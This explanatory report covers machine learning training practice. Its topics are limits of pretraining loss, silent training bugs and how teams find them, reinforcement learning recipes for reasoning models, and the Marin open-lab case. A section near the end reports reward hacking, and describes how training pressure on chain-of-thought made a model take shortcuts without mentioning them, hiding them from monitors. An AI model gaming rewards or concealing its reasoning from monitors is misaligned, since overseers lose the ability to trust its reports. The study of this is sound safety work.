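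Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would leave out reinforcement learning, which comes later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses this limit in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models with almost the same loss can end up with very different abilities, as shown by the figures from his reply given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In the last column, a higher capability index means a more capable model.

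| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than o1 or o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but capability indices showed no matching change in trend. In a research note described by Techkoll, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, which may be why the indices kept climbing during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat.

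A team also cannot tell from a given loss which abilities to expect. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half, but he says he does not know what they will be. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of loss failing to reflect ability. A model that could never produce the letter Z might still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter.

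## How do teams find bugs that raise no error?

A silent bug is an error that makes training worse without stopping the run or raising a warning, and the loss curve can still look healthy. For example, incomplete shuffling in the Sophia optimizer's code led the optimizer's developers to misjudge how good their method was.

### Why a broken run still learns

If a payroll program pays everyone half their salary, someone will complain. But nobody knows in advance what the billions of numbers inside a language model should be, so a wrong one does not stand out.

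Training can also compensate for mistakes in the code. Suppose a bug halves the values that one layer passes to the next. The software computes the gradient through the faulty code, so training can double the next layer's weights, and the model's predictions stay the same. Other mistakes do lasting harm but still let the model improve. If the code loses the gradients from one chip in ten, the gradients from the other nine still move the weights in roughly the right direction, but the model learns from less data than the team paid to process.

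Some damage appears only after training. In a 2024 talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Daniel Han described a bug in fine-tuning Llama 3. Two pieces of software each added the marker that opens a text, so every training example began with two copies, while the prompts that users later typed had only one. The fine-tuning runs finished normally, but the models were less accurate in use.

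### The wrong average

A batch is often too big for a chip's memory, so engineers split it into micro-batches, add up the gradients and update the parameters once at the end. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a guide to the company's widely used training library, four micro-batches of 8 examples act as one batch of 32. This should give the same result as processing all 32 at once.

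Often it did not. In October 2024 Han's company publicised the problem in Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). Common training software computed the average loss per token in each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2.0:

average of the averages = (3.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.5

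average over all tokens = (10 × 3.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.1

The gradient is wrong in the same way. Each token should count for 1% of the total, but in the faulty version each token in the short micro-batch counts for 5%, nine times as much as each token in the long one (about 0.56%).

According to a summary by Plushcap, someone first identified the problem in 2021. It probably lasted so long because no single line of code looked wrong. Averaging over tokens is correct for one batch, and the error appears only when the software combines several. The two averages agree when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, as in pretraining runs that cut text into equal blocks. Unsloth warned that the bug affected pretraining too, but those runs would have escaped most of it. In the runs it did affect, the loss still fell, and an engineer who noticed that the loss was slightly high could blame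 rounding.

Someone had to process the same data both ways and compare the results to find the bug. A PyTorch forum user did this in the thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, and worked out the cause from an example with sequences of 7 and 10 tokens. The problem was once obscure, but Fireworks AI, which sells training services, now has a documented option that lets customers choose whether to divide by the number of tokens or the number of sequences, with tokens as the default.

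### OpenAI's least likely suspect

Rare faults are harder to find than the averaging bug, which did the same thing every time. The best-known example of a rare fault comes from a discussion OpenAI released in April 2025, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewed three of the people who trained GPT-4.5.

During the run, the team was investigating several problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated. Some were crashes that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes the team describing these crashes as "very easy to dismiss". A run that saves checkpoints can resume after each crash.

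The engineers training GPT-4.5 voted on which theory about the bug was most likely. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that they first suspected OpenAI's own, more complicated kernels, the small programs that run on each chip. According to the team, quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, "the one that turned out to be the bug got the least votes". The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build their training software.

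The vote was reasonable, since so many people use that function that a serious bug seemed unlikely to have survived. But OpenAI wrote most of its kernels itself and used PyTorch's versions only in corner cases where speed hardly mattered. An engineer reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run reached a path most users never would. Hamamoto explains that certain patterns in the data sent the function down this path, where it accessed the wrong part of memory. The engineers fixed one line, and all the problems went away.

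A wrong memory access can crash a program or return a wrong number, depending on what is stored there, which may be why one fault looked like several.

The team described its refusal to tolerate such crashes as a matter of discipline, and arithmetic supports the policy. A fault that occurs about once in 1,000 steps will occur about 200 times in a 200,000-step run, but a 500-step test will miss it about 60% of the time. So the team may not see it until the full run, and if it sometimes produces wrong numbers instead of a crash, restarting does not undo them.

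A problem can have more than one cause, which a team may overlook if it found only one the last time. In 2026 OpenAI traced a series of rare crashes in its data infrastructure to a hardware fault and an 18-year-old software bug.

### How rounding can ruin a run

Some runs fail even though every formula in the code is correct. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had reported that the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. The explosion occurred when they used 16-bit numbers with Flash Attention, a fast method that computes attention in blocks to avoid storing the full table of scores. Ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers prevented it but slowed training. Qiu and Yao (2025) worked out the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

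The 16-bit format, BF16, keeps so few digits that between 4 and 8 it can store only multiples of 1/32. In one of Qiu and Yao's examples, two negative numbers add up to about −4.704. This lies between −4.6875 and −4.71875 but is closer to −4.71875, so the stored result is too negative by about 0.015.

Rounding errors like this usually go both ways and cancel out. In the failing runs they did not:

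1. To turn scores into weights, the software subtracts the highest score from all of them and takes exponentials. The top token gets a weight of exactly 1, and if several tokens tie, each of them does. (A later step rescales the weights to add up to one.)
2. The software multiplies each token's values by its weight and adds up the results. Multiplying by a fraction scrambles the last digits, so the rounding can go either way. Multiplying by exactly 1 leaves them alone. In some features the values were mostly negative, and adding them repeatedly rounded the sum in the negative direction.
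3. To compute the gradient, Flash Attention multiplies this output by the output's own gradient and adds up the products. That gradient was negative in the same features, so a negative error times a negative number gave a positive error.
4. The positive error entered the gradient of the query weights, which help to set the attention scores. Its effect there was roughly

error in the gradient ≈ constant × (sum of the errors over all tokens) × R

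where R is a pattern of numbers that was nearly the same for every token and every step. The errors therefore kept pushing the weights in one direction. The weights and activations grew until the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao found the cause of a failed run by elimination. They recorded the run's batches and replayed them in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time. Turning off block-by-block processing did not help, but using ordinary attention in only the second layer helped, as did computing the attention output in 32 bits for only six attention heads. They then narrowed the problem to a single multiplication.

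They then tested the explanation with a small change. When scores tie for first place, their version subtracts a different number, which keeps every weight below 1. With exact arithmetic, the result would be the same. In BF16, the change let GPT-2 train for 600,000 steps without an explosion. They studied only GPT-2, so the same chain of events may not explain failures in larger models or with 8-bit numbers. Reinforcement learning has a different numerical problem, which is that the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can give the same token different probabilities.

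### Chips that calculate wrongly

A defective chip can return a wrong result without reporting a fault. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

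Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

When the researchers reset the faulty machine's parameters to the correct values after every step, the error in its gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. When they let the errors accumulate, the parameters drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine, but the loss curves stayed nearly identical. One machine made no errors for about 450 steps and then began to drift. Another made errors constantly, but its loss curve showed no sign of them.

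Drift is not always harmful. When the team fine-tuned a model to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Shuffling the data differently would have changed the answers at least as much. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of a run, and the model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

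In these experiments, a faulty machine did all the computation. In a large run it would do a tiny share, so a small error would usually have less effect, but a large one can still spread. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that occasional faults could fill a model with invalid numbers or cause short spikes in its loss. The paper's software flags suspicious parameter updates and repeats the last step, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

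Catching smaller errors takes extra hardware. Ma and colleagues tried checksums, which are arithmetic checks that add little computation to each multiplication, and found them unreliable. They suggest having a spare machine repeat another machine's work at each step, choosing a different machine each time, and comparing the gradients.

### From quick checks to exact comparison

The quickest test is to train a model on the same handful of examples over and over. A working model should memorise them and reach a loss close to zero. If it can't, something is broken between the data and the parameter update, and the team finds out in minutes. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can memorise ten examples even if the code weights their tokens wrongly, so this test would have missed the averaging bug. Tools such as *torchtest2* (2026) package basic sanity checks for PyTorch models into a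 single command.

If last month's code worked and this month's does not, engineers can bisect the changes. They test the version halfway between, keep the half that contains the fault, and repeat. Searching a thousand changes takes about ten tests. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) maintains its own version of an open-source training library and merged updates from the original into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, its software trains a model for 50 steps and compares the loss, gradient norm and peak memory with a stored record. If any of these differs at all, the team bisects the changes.

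An exact match is possible only if the team can replay a run deterministically. To do that, it has to fix the random seeds, the order of the data, and the order in which chips add numbers. The order of addition matters because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c).

Engineers also compare a fast implementation with a slow, simple one they trust. *Building Machine Learning Systems for the Age of Really Big Models* (He, 2025) describes a bug in which softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gave significantly different results after a compiler had optimised it. It is hard to decide how large a difference to accept, because a gap of 0.0001 may be harmless in one layer and a sign of a serious bug in another.

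*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use at ByteDance, that compares two runs that should be identical and requires every bit to match. The system takes a short fingerprint of the data going into and out of each operation in both runs, then lines up the two records and reports the first mismatch.

They built it after incidents like one in a run on about a thousand GPUs. An alarm on the gradient norm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days switching settings and swapping kernels without success. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two operations finishes first, in a PyTorch kernel that had contained the bug for seven years. It corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The loss was identical to a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. The engineers had been searching the forward pass,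 where the symptom appeared, but the error had happened in the backward pass of the previous step.

The table gives some of the cases from ByteDance.

| Symptom | Cause | Time by hand | Time with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss diverges after about 3,080 steps | Race condition in a PyTorch kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Mismatched data shapes on one group of chips | One bit corrupted by hardware | 14 days | 30 minutes |
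| Attention gradients drift | Kernel does not wait for earlier work to finish | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| Run diverges after resuming from a checkpoint | Overwritten step counter in the optimizer | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Tokens drift between experts | Mismatch in how the router counts them | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The times with OpGuard are engineers' estimates of how long they spent reading its report, and exclude the time to replay the runs. OpGuard located the fault in all 20 production failures that engineers used it to investigate. A tool that compares numbers within a tolerance flagged 11 of them, and left engineers an average of 46 kernels to search. While monitoring live runs, OpGuard also found 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks but were silently corrupting data.

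Engineers can also look for silent bugs without a second run by writing down conditions that should hold in any healthy run and having software check them during training. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes an early version, built from a catalogue of common mistakes and the conditions that each one breaks. In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues presented TrainCheck, which works out the conditions automatically from records of programs that train correctly. For example, copies of the same weights on different chips should be identical. The team recreated 20 silent errors from real projects, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training step. It also found six new bugs in popular libraries. People had already found the 20 recreated errors, so the detection rate could be lower for stranger ones.

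### Where should an engineer look first?

Software can now find the point where two runs that should match diverge. People still have to suspect a problem, choose a trusted run as the reference, and recognise which differences don't matter. When ByteDance's engineers first use OpGuard on a new model, they typically find two to ten harmless mismatches, such as leftover values in unused memory. Each takes a few minutes to dismiss, and a one-line rule then filters it out permanently.

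Comparing two runs also cannot reveal a mistake that both share. If a new idea performs poorly, the comparison cannot show whether the idea or its implementation is at fault, because there is no correct implementation to compare with.

Teams also have to judge which warnings to pursue. According to Lockwood's transcript, one member of the GPT-4.5 team guessed that when something in the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. A team can't investigate every oddity and still finish, but ignoring them all would have left the torch.sum bug in place.

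Experts' first guesses were poor in the published cases. OpenAI's engineers ranked the true cause last, and one at ByteDance admitted, "We had been chasing the wrong subsystem for almost a week." But these are the cases that experts could not solve quickly. ByteDance's engineers turn to OpGuard only after quicker attempts have failed, and nobody records the bugs whose cause an experienced colleague guessed correctly in the first ten minutes. Past problems with known answers would test such guesses more fairly, and OpenAI has used some of its own to test AI agents.

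## What do practitioners know about reinforcement learning for reasoning models?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from text it generates itself, whereas in pretraining it learns mostly from text that people wrote. A fault during RL can therefore make the next batch of text worse, and the model then learns from that batch. Practitioners have developed rules for keeping RL stable, many of them published in 2025, and researchers have begun to test which ones matter.

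### From a checked answer to a change in the weights

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. A simple reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Much of the practical work goes into making the answer check reliable. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes using a language model to rewrite mathematics problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b) / c, the new question asks for a + b + c. Microsoft AI turned most multiple-choice questions into open ones, because a model can guess the right letter. It also looked for wrong answer keys. When its strongest solver rarely matched the listed answer, a judge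 model compared that answer with the solver's most common one, showing the two in random order. If the judge picked the solver's answer, the team dropped the problem.

Most teams start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The software samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

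Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

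All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so if a correct answer wanders for a page before reaching the solution, training reinforces the wandering too. The useful steps stand out only over many answers.

The software usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them, so GRPO keeps track of a ratio for each token:

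ratio = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it

GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio, but limits the ratio's effect by clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, the batch stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once that token has become 20% more likely.

### Which problems and answers to learn from

The ByteDance-led team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the trained model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, and it added its own techniques one at a time.

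| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace problems on which all answers agree | 50 |

The smaller gains are weak evidence because this exam has only 30 problems. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of luck on individual problems but doesn't make up for having so few of them. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the team added the techniques.

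The largest gain came from replacing uninformative problems. As a model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems contribute nothing to the update. The team kept sampling new problems until the model had given both right and wrong answers to every problem in the batch.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this method discards the hardest problems and skews training towards those of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 answers in a group will be wrong, so the software will usually discard the problem. The paper proposes varying the number of answers sampled per problem so that hard problems get enough attempts to produce a correct answer.

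To avoid generating large groups of answers for problems that are too hard or too easy, Microsoft AI first samples 16 answers and continues to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the 16 are correct. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it also helped to drop a problem permanently once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

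Answer length causes a different problem. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic resembles the averaging bug that Unsloth publicised. A long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which can push the model towards longer wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may account for some of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, growth that looked like the model learning to think for longer.

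The same paper also objects to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Its corrected method, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. The objection to the standard deviation seems to matter less in practice. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or didn't divide at all. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that correcting the length bias did not change the result of its comparison between training on only correct answers and training on only wrong ones.

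Teams also have to decide how to treat answers that reach the length limit. Marking them wrong punishes sound reasoning that was cut off. In *DAPO*, ignoring these answers raised the AIME score by six points. The paper then adds a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

Microsoft AI's penalty depends on difficulty:

penalty = 0.25 × share of answers that are correct × answer length / maximum length

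An answer that uses half the allowed length loses 0.1 in reward if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.025 if it solves it 20% of the time. The model learns to be brief on easy problems and can still write at length on hard ones. The company raised the maximum length in stages, from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and removed the penalty at the last stage.

### Keeping the answers varied

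RL works only if the model's answers to the same problem differ. Engineers monitor this through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so all its answers to a problem earn the same reward and learning stops.

Ordinary clipping can contribute to the collapse. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore quickly become near-certain, while an unusual token that might lead to a better line of reasoning becomes more likely only slowly.

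*DAPO* addresses this by raising the upper limit to 0.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.2. This small change compounds, so if a token reached the limit in ten successive rounds, its probability would grow about twelvefold, compared with sixfold under the old limit. The team kept the lower limit because relaxing it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero and make the answers less varied.

Microsoft AI found that the upper clipping limit needed careful tuning because entropy exploded when the limit was too high and collapsed when it was too low. The company built a controller that adjusts the limit after every step, loosening it when entropy falls below a target of 0.3 and tightening it when entropy rises above the target. A token's probability can grow to between 2.5 and 5 times its old value before clipping, compared with 1.28 times in *DAPO*. Both teams trained successfully, so the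 value of the limit is of little use outside its own recipe. The controller saves an engineer from having to watch the entropy curve and adjust the limit by hand, although someone still has to choose the target.

Ordinary clipping in GRPO deliberately doesn't limit the ratio when a token in a wrong answer has become much more likely since the model wrote it. This lets training correct the mistake at full strength, but with a ratio of 1,000, the token's gradient would be a thousand times as large as normal. Microsoft AI traced some sudden jumps in its gradient norm to such cases and capped the ratio at 50.

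Many teams have also dropped the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the original. Earlier RL methods for chatbots used it to keep the model from changing too much while it learned people's preferences. *DAPO* leaves it out on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. Khatri and colleagues also trained without it, but they note that ProRL, which trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours, used a KL penalty together with occasional resets to keep its long run stable. The penalty may therefore still be useful in some recipes.

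### When two programs disagree about the same model

Generating answers takes far more computing time than training on them. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated answers and 768 trained the model. Teams use one program built for fast generation and another for training. Both hold the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the model is trained on answers that effectively came from a slightly different model.

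Small differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs typically disagree by 0.1% on the probability of each token in a 10,000-token answer. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the probability of the whole answer is off by about 10%. If the errors are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 22,000.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks which experts process each token. A tiny numerical difference can make the router pick a different expert, which abruptly changes the token's probability. Weight updates have the same effect. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that after a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer were different.

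The Qwen team's remedy, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one for the whole answer:

answer ratio = (product of all the token ratios)^(1 / number of tokens)

If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is 1.001, so one rerouted token has little effect. Microsoft AI kept token ratios but recorded which experts the generating program used and made the training program use the same ones.

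Researchers have proposed three main ways to reduce the remaining mismatch:

- **Correct for it.** The training program multiplies each token's contribution by its own probability for the token divided by the generating program's, up to a cap. This importance correction adds little computation but leaves the cause in place.
- **Use more precise numbers.** The Chinese company MiniMax found a large part of the error in the last layer of its M1 model (2025) and computed that layer in 32 bits in both programs. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing the usual 16-bit format, BF16, with FP16, which rounds eight times more finely. FP16 covers a narrower range of values, so training again needs the kind of loss scaling that Meta's engineers had to watch on OPT.
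- **Match the kernels.** In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab made the two programs produce identical results. In their test, an uncorrected run collapsed, while one with matched kernels stayed stable. Matched kernels are slower, and engineers have to maintain them for every new model and chip.

Microsoft AI used BF16 in both programs and found it more stable than the less precise formats it tried. This is consistent with the case for FP16, which is more precise than BF16.

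Some causes of mismatch were harder to guess. To avoid odd words, Microsoft AI's generating program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 97% of the probability. The training program still considered the whole vocabulary, and runs could diverge within a few steps. The team fixed this by saving the list of allowed tokens at each position and applying it in training too. They also noticed that foreign words tended to appear in the model's English reasoning when the two programs' probabilities differed sharply. A small penalty for each non-English word helped keep training stable, and restricting sampling to likely tokens worked about as well.

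Before the team had these repairs, small discrepancies sometimes built up until a run collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, the standard remedy in pretraining, often failed because the damage had entered the weights many steps before the scores fell. Instead, the team collected about a million successful answers from the run, trained a fresh copy of the pre-RL model to imitate them, and resumed RL from that model.

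Several details of this restart would have been hard to guess without experiments. Answers from several late checkpoints worked better than answers from the final one alone, perhaps because they were more varied, but answers from very early checkpoints made results worse. Picking answers at random worked better than picking the shortest, and including wrong answers made little difference.

### Which tricks survive a fair test?

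Most of these rules come from teams that tried something on their own model and kept it when the score rose, but a score can rise for other reasons. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by about 29 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, and rewarding answers at random raised it by about 21. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama.

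Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours tokens that are already likely, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. This model often wrote out code while reasoning, and its answers were more often correct when it did. Training made it write code more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model had been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, it could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

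A gain on one family of models is poor evidence for a general rule, and many published tricks, including those in *DAPO*, came from tests on Qwen models. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) retested popular techniques under the same conditions, although again on Qwen models, and found that some helped only certain kinds of model. For example, raising the upper clipping limit did more for models already tuned to follow instructions than for base models. A simple method with only two of the techniques outperformed both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe. Khatri and colleagues point out that these small-scale comparisons do not show how a method behaves with much more computation.

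To find that out, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining took on the same type of chip. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the share of held-out problems that a model solved after an amount of computation C:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The pass rate is then 0.40 at 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 at 8,000 and 0.58 at 16,000.

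The curve separates how fast a method learns from how well it can eventually perform, which a single score combines. Small batches and short answers looked better early in training but had lower limits on performance, so a team that chose its method from short runs would have chosen wrongly.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The recipe's fitted ceiling was 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02 estimated from three repeated runs.

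They also removed one technique at a time from the finished recipe, and most of the resulting ceilings were similar. Computing the last layer in 32 bits had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added it to a basic recipe. In the full recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Similarly, the loss formulas GSPO and CISPO (a MiniMax formula that limits a token's weight without discarding the token) had much higher ceilings than DAPO's formula early in the study, but putting DAPO's formula back into the finished recipe mainly slowed learning.

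These techniques probably overlap, since several of them limit the damage from the same unstable ratios. That would explain why experienced people disagree about which techniques matter. Each person may be right about a recipe that already includes some of the other techniques.

The S-shaped curve is in dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that gains usually level off only with far more computation than most teams can afford, and that several groups now fit a straight line against the logarithm of computation. Microsoft AI also describes its gains as following such a line over thousands of steps. In the 2026 comparison, both curves fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they give very different long-range forecasts. A straight line through the first two points of the invented example would predict 0.64 at 16,000 GPU-hours, which is already above the ceiling.

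In the comparison, forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the computation used to fit them, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. Most of Khatri and colleagues' successful forecasts also extended to twice the computation, and the longest extended to a little under three times. Their results give a team good reason to trust a forecast of the second half of a run, but much less reason to trust the estimated ceiling.

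### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Models in RL sometimes learn to reward hack, which means collecting the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the tests. They often mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, where a person or a monitoring program can spot it. Many developers therefore avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model might keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

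Google estimated the effect from an existing small run, not part of any production model, in which training had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs rose in proportion to the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

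Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Someone who monitored the first run only by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

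The rule is easy to state but harder to follow. A Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reports breaches at another leading developer (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning). This is another kind of silent bug, because nothing crashes when a penalty reaches the wrong text. Redwood Research adds that if a company uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model might partly inherit the habit of leaving things out.

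## How much of this know-how is tacit, and how much is only unpublished?

When a company releases a document it used to keep private, there is a rough test of whether the know-how in question was tacit or only unpublished. If competent outsiders read the document and can then do something they could not do before, the knowledge they lacked was only unpublished. If they still need help from the people who wrote it, at least some of what they lacked was tacit, as it was for the British laser builders.

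The test can mislead. Outsiders with enough skill may still fail because they have too few chips or no licensed books. They may also fill a gap by trial and error, as the Australian group did with sapphire. And competent outsiders bring practical skill from earlier work, so the test measures only what separates one experienced group from another and misses some of what a beginner would need.

### An open lab and its loss spikes

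The closest thing to a fair test of this question is Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024 and later joined the non-profit Open Athena. Marin publishes its code, data and run logs, including failures. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. It copied the layer sizes from OLMo 2, a family of models that Ai2 had released with its code and training data, and took about 97% of the pretraining text from a public Nvidia collection. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), one person kept the run going on most days while working mainly on other things.

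The loss spiked far more often than it had with Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's retrospective, some outsiders following the run said the team was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Another reason the team felt safe, according to Marin's public log of the spikes, was that the model was well ahead of its smaller ones for the same amount of computation.

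The team tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2, then limited unusually large updates. Luca Soldaini of the OLMo team suggested skipping such updates, and Marin modelled its code for this on OLMo's. The spikes became milder, but at step 80,000 they became unavoidable. Switching to the Muon optimizer helped only briefly.

Adding QK-Norm stopped the spikes. The method rescales the query and key vectors before the model multiplies them, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. The loss recovered from the change within about 10 billion tokens. The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already recommended QK-Norm in their reports. Marin had considered it at the start but decided against it because the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it, a decision the retrospective attributes to "hubris". Meta also seemed to have trained larger Llama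 models without it.

So the fix was already published, and the tip from an experienced colleague did not solve the problem. The retrospective does thank six people by name for advice on the spikes, and those conversations may have steered the team towards QK-Norm. But Marin mainly lacked a way to tell which published warnings applied to its own run, and the people it asked disagreed about that.

The finished model scored higher than OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter version on 14 of 19 tests. Ai2's release therefore passes the disclosure test fairly well, since outsiders with the records and some informal advice built a slightly better model.

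Marin later made an easily preventable mistake when it trained on a cached dataset that contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on these questions lowered the model's score to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparison model, because the leaked copies used a different format from the standard test. Marin found the leak only because the score was so odd, and it now checks for such files.

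### What do playbooks still leave out?

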